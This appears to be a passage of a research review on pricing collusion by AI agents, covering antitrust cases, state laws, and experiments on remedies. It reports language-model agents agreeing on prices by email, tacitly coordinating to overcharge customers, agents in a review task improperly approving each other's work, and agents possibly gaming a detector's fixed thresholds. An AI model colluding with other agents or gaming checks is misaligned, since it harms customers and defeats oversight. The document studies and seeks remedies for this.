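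An agent's written reasoning could help the defence. If the agent writes in its notes that undercutting would start a price war, an economist has good evidence of tacit collusion, but the firm's lawyers can use the same notes to explain the high price without any agreement. The law is less clear about agents that signal through prices, because the airlines accused of negotiating through fare filings settled before any court ruled on the question.

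The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can punish tacit coordination under the Competition Act only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But it can also open a market investigation, an inquiry into why a whole market works badly. In that investigation, it may be able to remedy coordination without first establishing whether the businesses reached a common understanding.

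### Agents that send each other messages

If two shop managers had written the emails in which Vending-Bench agents proposed and accepted common prices, a court would have little trouble finding an agreement. A manager who undercut an agreed price floor by a cent, as the GPT-5.6 Sol agent did, would still have fixed prices. The Third Circuit repeats a principle from a 1942 Supreme Court case that prices "are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators keep to them.

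The legal outcome is less clear when the managers knew nothing about the emails. US courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In the casino case, people chose the software and supplied the data, and the alleged agreement was between their companies. Two managers who only told their agents to maximise profit made no comparable choice to cooperate. A court would have to decide whether an agent can make such a commitment for its principal.

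### Rivals that use one vendor's software

Lawyers compare a cartel run through a shared supplier to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, the competing customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers is the rim. Without a rim, each customer just has its own contract with the same supplier.

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same pricing software, sold by Cendyn, and two federal appeals courts reached different results. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, which a trial judge had dismissed. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported in October that the Third Circuit had refused to reconsider.

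The Atlantic City guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn confidential prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their rivals did the same and that the software combined the data. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of Cendyn's recommendations, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode the rest. In 2022, according to the complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Because casinos make much of their money from guests who gamble, the court treated this as a sign that the hotels had acted against their own interest. The court has decided only that the allegations are plausible enough for the case to continue, not that they are true.

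Law firms disagree about what the two rulings mean together. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* calls them an emerging split between the courts, while Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the difference to the facts the guests alleged. Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus forming that a claim can survive if rivals' confidential data was pooled but fails if the rivals only used the same software. The Third Circuit's reasoning fits this reading, because the court distinguished the hotels from businesses that separately use the same spreadsheet formula.

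Two shops that rent the same language model, write their own prompts and supply only public prices look more like the spreadsheet users, even if the model tended to give both high prices. If the provider also retrained the model on their confidential sales data, as in Cao and Hu's theory, their situation would be closer to the Atlantic City case. Plaintiffs would still have to connect the shops to each other, for example by showing that each knew about the pooling and expected the other to follow the model's advice.

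### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their pricing. A federal judge approved the government's settlement in May 2026. According to Newsday, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. The Department of Justice lists these main terms:

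- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competing landlords' non-public data, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- Its current models may not pick out areas smaller than a state.
- It may not require landlords to accept a recommendation or reward them for doing so.
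- Any limit on price cuts must match the limit on increases. The government had alleged that recommendations could rise above a ceiling but never fall below a floor.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. It binds only RealPage, but a similar rule on training data would affect language-model providers that learn from their customers' sales. Such a rule would delay the feedback that Cao and Hu describe but not prevent it, because the provider could still use last year's prices.

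The settlement mostly restricts non-public data, but the agents in most pricing experiments saw only their rivals' posted prices and their own results. Under a later Justice Department judgment in the same litigation, asking rents are public if a landlord would give them to any prospective tenant. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The experiments support the economic side of this objection, but high prices without an agreement are not legally price fixing.

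Renters have also sued. In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 landlords pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' case against RealPage continues.

California's AB 325 amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, from January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the competitor data can be public. A language model might therefore qualify if two shops use it to set prices and give it each other's posted prices, although a court could decide that shops with different prompts use different methods.

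Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) quotes the statute as banning the use of such an algorithm only "as part of" a contract, combination or conspiracy, so the definition matters less than it seems to. Someone who coerces another business into adopting the recommended price can break the law without such an agreement. The statute also makes it easier to start a case, since a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, but plaintiffs still have to prove the agreement later.

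New York's law is narrower and addresses pricing algorithms only for residential property, according to *AB 325 and SB 763* by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith. New Jersey passed two laws in summer 2026, one on rent-setting algorithms and one on surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to set individual prices.

### Who answers for an agent's conduct

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee. The algorithm stays under the firm's control, so the firm cannot avoid liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in a passage quoted by the Third Circuit that if a person may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell the firms what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

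Treating an agent like an employee works well when agents form a cartel by email, because the firm cannot blame the software. But this only settles whose conduct it was, not whether the conduct was illegal. A human employee may lawfully watch a rival's prices and decide not to undercut them, so an agent treated like an employee may do so too.

Another approach is to base liability on what the firm could have foreseen. A California Assembly analysis of a draft bill describes a test based on what a user of a common pricing algorithm "knows or should know". The CMA similarly warns businesses that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them so. A firm that took sensible precautions would not be liable under such a test.

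It is hard to apply to tacit collusion because the outcome also depends on the rivals' agents, which the firm cannot inspect. In Lee's study, for example, DeepSeek firms captured far more of the possible profit alongside Gemini firms than among themselves, so a firm that had carefully tested its DeepSeek agent against copies of that agent would have seen little reason to worry.

A more radical proposal is to test the algorithm's conduct instead of looking for intent. Harrington argued in 2018 that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules does not violate Section 1, and proposed a way to make it unlawful. The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues could serve as a test of conduct, since it needs only a seller's data, not evidence of its motives.

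The best objection to a conduct test is that it would require a firm to price as if its rivals would not react, although any sensible manager takes their reactions into account. The test can also punish the wrong firm, because the firm that holds the high price often isn't the one that earns the most from it. Fining the price leader would leave the larger profit untouched, and fining its follower would punish the seller that had cut its price further. Proof of an agreement reduces this problem, because every firm that joined is at fault however the profit was divided.

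A market investigation avoids part of the difficulty because it aims to make the market work better in future, not to assign blame. It seems a better fit than a fine for agents that only watch prices. Where agents have exchanged promises about prices, treating them like employees is more practical, since otherwise a firm could escape liability by not reading its agent's emails.

Competition authorities have so far mostly issued warnings. When the Justice Department announced the RealPage settlement in November 2025, it said that competing companies must make independent pricing decisions and promised vigorous enforcement as AI tools spread. According to Crowell & Moring, the department maintained in a later settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge that competitors can violate the Sherman Act without communicating directly. Enforcers must still prove an agreement. The CMA said in March 2026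 that AI agents could in theory learn something like tacit coordination without being told to, and reminded businesses that a breach of competition law can cost them up to 10% of annual turnover.

### Records that could serve as evidence

A language-model agent can leave a much fuller record than a manager who sets prices by intuition, but the records are usually spread over several companies.

| Record | What it could help to prove | Who is likely to hold it |
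|---|---|---|
| Prompts and earlier versions of them | What the firm asked for, and whether rivals received the same wording from a vendor | The firm, or the vendor that runs its agent |
| Notes and written reasoning | Whether the agent mentioned a deal, feared retaliation or misjudged demand | The firm, its vendor or the model provider |
| Messages between agents | An offer, an acceptance or a threat | Both firms and the operator of the channel |
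| Recommended prices, final prices and overrides | Parallel pricing, and how far staff relied on the agent | The firm and its vendor; a marketplace has the final prices |
| Training data and model versions | Whether rivals' confidential data influenced the advice | The model provider |

A prompt could matter most as evidence if a vendor wrote it. The Third Circuit gave weight to an allegation that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". A vendor that put similar advice into the standard prompt for competing shops would create comparable written evidence. If an agent reached the same idea on its own, its notes would be much weaker evidence of an agreement.

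*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that firms disclose the prompts they use for pricing. Jain and Kiran had two Gemini agents decide how much of each of two products to produce. With a neutral prompt about efficiency, the agents had divided the products completely after two rounds. With a prompt about dominating the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, an investigator who found only the words "efficient decision-making" would have no evidence of intent, and a firm could add aggressive language to its prompt to make itself look competitive.

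The RealPage judgment requires the company to let the government inspect its code and, on request, to provide documents that describe how it trains the software and how the software determines prices. Code alone would explain little about a language-model agent's prices, because they depend largely on the prompt, the agent's notes and the model's weights. An equivalent order would have to cover those as well, and some of them may belong to a provider that is not a party to the case.

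Private plaintiffs have a harder time because they generally have to present a plausible case before they can demand a company's internal records. The Third Circuit made this easier by ruling that the hotel guests did not have to explain how Cendyn's proprietary software worked at that stage. But the guests already had industry statistics and the vendor's public statements. Customers of two shops with separate pricing agents might have only high prices that move together, and a judge could dismiss their case before anyone read the agents' notes. An authority with investigative powers could ask for the notes sooner, if the firms had kept them.

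## Tests of ways to prevent or end the collusion

An authority or marketplace that finds collusion still has to lower prices. Researchers have tried changing what pricing agents read, what they earn, whom they compete with, how they are trained and what they remember. A good remedy would lower prices to the competitive level and no further, because a firm may legitimately keep the profit it earns under competition. In the standard market with two firms, that profit is 0.223 per firm per period.

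### Telling the agents not to collude

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how to do so, and ran each pairing five times. With two patient agents, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. With one patient and one short-sighted agent, it fell from 2.00 to 1.05.

The instruction ended the high prices, but the new prices are barely above the cost of 1 and far below the competitive price of 1.47. By the demand formula, each patient agent earned about 0.022 per period, a tenth of what it would have earned if both had charged the competitive price. Either agent could have more than tripled its profit by raising its own price to 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.04.

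Prices fell much less, from 2.09 to 1.44, when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's prices. Agents that could see each other's prices may have taken the instruction as a reason to keep undercutting. An agent cannot systematically undercut its rival without price data.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning instead of an instruction. Garra told two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. With Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven markets stayed above the competitive price. Garra did not test whether the fall could be due to chance.

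Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a written prohibition had no reliable effect on collusion. They used the market of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much to make of two products and each firm can make one of them at a lower cost. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per condition. In one condition, every prompt included a fixed "constitution" that forbade collusion and market division.

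Each run received a score from 0 to 4 for how much more the firms specialised, and how much more concentrated each product's market was, than under competition. A competing firm makes 1.75 times as much of its lower-cost product as of the other. A run scores 4, and counts as severe, if a firm makes more than about five times as much, or if concentration is high enough. The average score was 3.10 without the constitution and 3.02 with it, and the share of severe runs was 50% without it and 44% with it.

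Both studies used GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model does not explain why the two prohibitions had such different effects. In the quantity market, GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with the constitution, although this increase may be due to chance because each condition had only 15 runs. The small number of runs in Keppo and colleagues' test is not a good explanation either, because the average price in that test fell by more than a dollar while prices varied by only a few cents between runs.

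The type of market is a more likely reason. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban on collusion by undercutting its rival. In the quantity market, even a firm that isn't colluding makes more of its lower-cost product, so an agent may not recognise extreme specialisation as collusion. The outcome measures differ too. If an agent responded to the constitution by making more of its main product, customers would pay less, but its specialisation score would not improve.

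GPT-5-mini may also react unusually strongly to wording in price markets. Two short-sighted agents had charged 1.05 even without the instruction. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same text into both markets and recording prices as well as specialisation.

A firm can add a prohibition to its own agent's prompt, and a vendor can include one in the prompt it supplies to all its customers. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add a prohibition and that an authority may be unable to verify that they have. The tests don't show what happens to a firm that adds one when its rival does not.

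### Fines under a public rulebook

In their third condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replaced the constitution with enforcement from outside the agents. They call the rulebook a governance graph because it lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. It works as follows:

1. After each round, a detection program examines the public record for firms that change output together, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, high concentration and strong specialisation. The program uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
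2. When the evidence crosses a threshold, a second program moves the firm one step along a ladder from active to warned, fined and suspended. It can make only the moves listed in the rulebook, and it logs each one.
3. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds.
4. A firm that behaves well for two rounds in a row can earn a credit, which lowers its fine by one level. Penalties can also expire.
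5. Before the next round, both agents read a notice about their status, the possible penalties and how to recover. They remain free to choose any quantity.

The ladder should deter collusion if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. In this market, a firm earns 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if the firms divide the products completely, so $\Delta\pi$ is 356. The lowest fine would take 630 of the 1,800. It deters a firm that expects to pay it in more than 56% of collusive rounds. For a fine of 100%, the threshold is 20%.

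The average score fell from 3.10 to 1.82, and the share of severe runs fell from 50% to 5.6%. Scores fell for all six combinations of models. The threat of penalties alone was not enough, though. The system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

These results may overstate the benefit to customers. The detection program and the score use the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, so agents that read how to recover could improve their score by satisfying the detector, even if prices did not fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The agents also received new guidance every round along with the fines, so the comparison with a fixed constitution does not isolate the effect of the fines. Isolating it would require a condition with the same notices but no fines.

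Enforcement also seems to have cost the firms some legitimate profit. Their average total profit over a run fell from 79,829 to 66,815, which is at most about what competing firms would have earned. Even perfect collusion earns the two firms only 3,600 per round, so runs with an average total of 79,829 must have lasted at least 23 rounds, and competing firms would have earned at least 66,444 over that many rounds. If the runs were longer, the fined firms earned less than competing firms. The published "profit excess" can't be used for this comparison because it divides a whole run's profit by the competitive profit of one round.

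A marketplace could run such a system for rival sellers, because it can see how much each one sells and could write the fines into its terms of service. It would have to set the thresholds separately for each product, because firms with very different costs specialise even when they compete, and a single limit on concentration would punish them for being efficient. Outside a marketplace, a competition authority would generally have to prove an agreement before it could fine anyone.

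### Damages the agents are not told about

Garra also tested a penalty that the agents could notice only through their profits. It is based on a model by Harrington in which damages grow with the amount that a cartel has overcharged. An agent sees the profit

$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \phi X$$

Here $X$ is the firm's accumulated overcharge, which fades by 10% per period, and $\pi$ is what the firm earned before the penalty. The detection probability, $\phi$, stays low until the average price over 25 periods is a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. After that, it rises with the price.

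The penalty would cut the profit of two firms that stayed at the monopoly price from 0.337 each to 0.174, less than the 0.223 they could earn legitimately. In the seven markets with the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, and only three markets stayed above the competitive price. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' notes that they had recognised the penalty.

The same formula still allows moderate collusion. At a shared price of about 1.65, each firm would keep 0.27 after the penalty. The agents did not settle on that price, but more patient or better-informed agents might. A regulator could make the formula stricter, but it would then risk penalising firms that had only misjudged demand.

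To calculate the damages, a regulator would need to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand. A marketplace could estimate costs and demand and charge higher fees to sellers that price above the competitive level. A regulator would need a new law to deduct money from sellers for high prices alone.

### An extra seller

In another test by Garra, a third seller joined the market and set a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in every period. This range was centred on the competitive price for two firms, so the third seller was not deliberately undercutting the others. Its entry lowered the competitive price for the two language-model agents to 1.39. They charged less than that in all 14 markets, whether they had the profit prompt or the sales prompt.

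The table compares the remedies tested in price-setting markets. Profits are calculated from the demand formula, as if both agents had charged the average price in every period. Garra's rows are for the profit prompt.

| Remedy | Price without it | Price with it | Profit per firm with it | Profit per firm under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to collude (Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents) | 2.31 | 1.04 | 0.022 | 0.223 |
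| Warning about a regulator (Garra) | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.266 | 0.223 |
| Expected damages (Garra) | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.226 after penalties | 0.223 |
| Extra seller (Garra) | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.124 | 0.139 |

Damages came closest to leaving firms with exactly their legitimate profit. The extra seller reduced their profit more, but most of that loss came from ordinary competition, which no firm has a right to avoid. Only the difference between 0.139 and 0.124 came from pricing too low. These results are exploratory because Garra used one model and seven runs per condition.

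By the same formula, the extra seller would earn about 0.10 per period, before any fixed costs. A marketplace could therefore offer its own product or recruit another seller, possibly without a subsidy. An authority can make entry easier but usually cannot supply a competitor. The new seller also has to price independently, because if it ran the same language model with the same prompt, it might settle on the high price too, as three patient agents did in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues.

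### Training agents with different goals

A developer can also change an agent's tendencies before any firm writes a prompt for it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Each training example gave the reasoning and the best choice for a given set of preferences in a simple economic game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The "rational" version learned to pursue only its own payoff, while the "moral" version also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

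Lu and colleagues then had these agents set prices in a market with two firms. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all the agents charged more than the competitive price. Unmodified GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the rational version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, unmodified GPT-4o still charged slightly more than the competitive price. The rational version charged the competitive price, and the moral version charged far less.

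The moral version's low prices are surprising. If each seller asked only which price would be best for the two firms if both charged it, the answer would be the monopoly price. The training may have taught the model a more general concern for others, including customers, but low prices alone cannot confirm that.

With the competitive prompt, the moral version lost some legitimate profit by charging too little, while the rational version lost none. A firm would therefore have little reason to choose the moral version, and either version could still charge high prices if the firm's prompt encouraged it.

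A model provider could apply such training to the model that all its customers use, including customers that compete with each other. It could not change agents that run on another company's model, and some customers might switch to a provider whose agents earn more. An authority would therefore have to hold all providers to the same requirement and test their agents with several prompts.

### Replacing agents and erasing their memory

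In all of these tests, the remedy was in place from the start. An authority usually intervenes after prices have settled, and might then ask a firm to replace its agent or delete the agent's notes. Cahyono tested this in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna. Five pairs of agents played 30 periods in the standard market with the profit prompt. Cahyono then ran three 10-period continuations of each market. One kept both agents, one replaced a single agent with a copy that had no memory, and one replaced both.

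In the pilot, prices counted as collusive if both firms charged between about 1.70 and 2.31. Collusion formed in three markets, while prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price. In the three collusive markets, both prices were in the collusive range in all 30 periods when Cahyono kept both agents, in 9 of 30 with one agent replaced, and in 1 of 30 with both replaced.

Replacing the agents ended the collusion by raising prices, so it was not a successful remedy. The new agents opened near the highest price mentioned in their prompt, above the monopoly price. Cahyono therefore did not treat the pilot as a usable test of whether collusion persists.

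The main results come from the joint task of Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents approve each other's work without the evidence the rules require. Cahyono saved 15 histories of established collusion for each of three models and restarted them with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents approved work improperly.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
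|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents mostly kept colluding after the reward that had led them to collude was gone. They did stop when Cahyono removed the cause, a limit on message length that had kept them from sending the required evidence. Erasing both memories also ended the collusion, but deleting only part of the record usually did not. Cahyono deleted either the past chat, the private reflections or the stated reasons for earlier verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

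The penalty was a weak test of fines. An agent earned 10 points for correctly approving good work and nothing for rejecting it, so the 10-point penalty left it no worse off than if it had rejected the work. By contrast, Garra's damages made the monopoly price less profitable than the competitive one.

Market collusion also differs from the joint task because high prices remain profitable for both firms after an authority deletes their agents' notes. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories but kept the reward in place, collusion formed again within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. An authority might therefore need to erase the memories of agents in a market repeatedly.

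Public data can also take the place of an agent's own memory. In a second pilot, based on the auction of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers with no memory read the record of past trades and asked for the same price as before. That auction gave sellers no reason to undercut each other, so it did not fairly test whether the old price would last in a competitive market. Still, a pricing agent that loses its notes but keeps its price history could return to an old price in the same way.

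Deleting an agent's notes harms even a firm that competes, because the agent loses what it has learned about customers. In Fish and colleagues' tests with a single seller, GPT-4 found the best price far less often without its notes.

A firm can replace only its own agent and erase only that agent's notes, so its rival's agent behaves as before unless the rival does the same. A provider can retire an old model for all its customers, but the agents' notes and price histories may be stored elsewhere and carry over to the next model. An authority with the legal power could order every seller in a market to reset its agent at the same time. It would first have to copy the notes, since they may be the best evidence of why prices were high.
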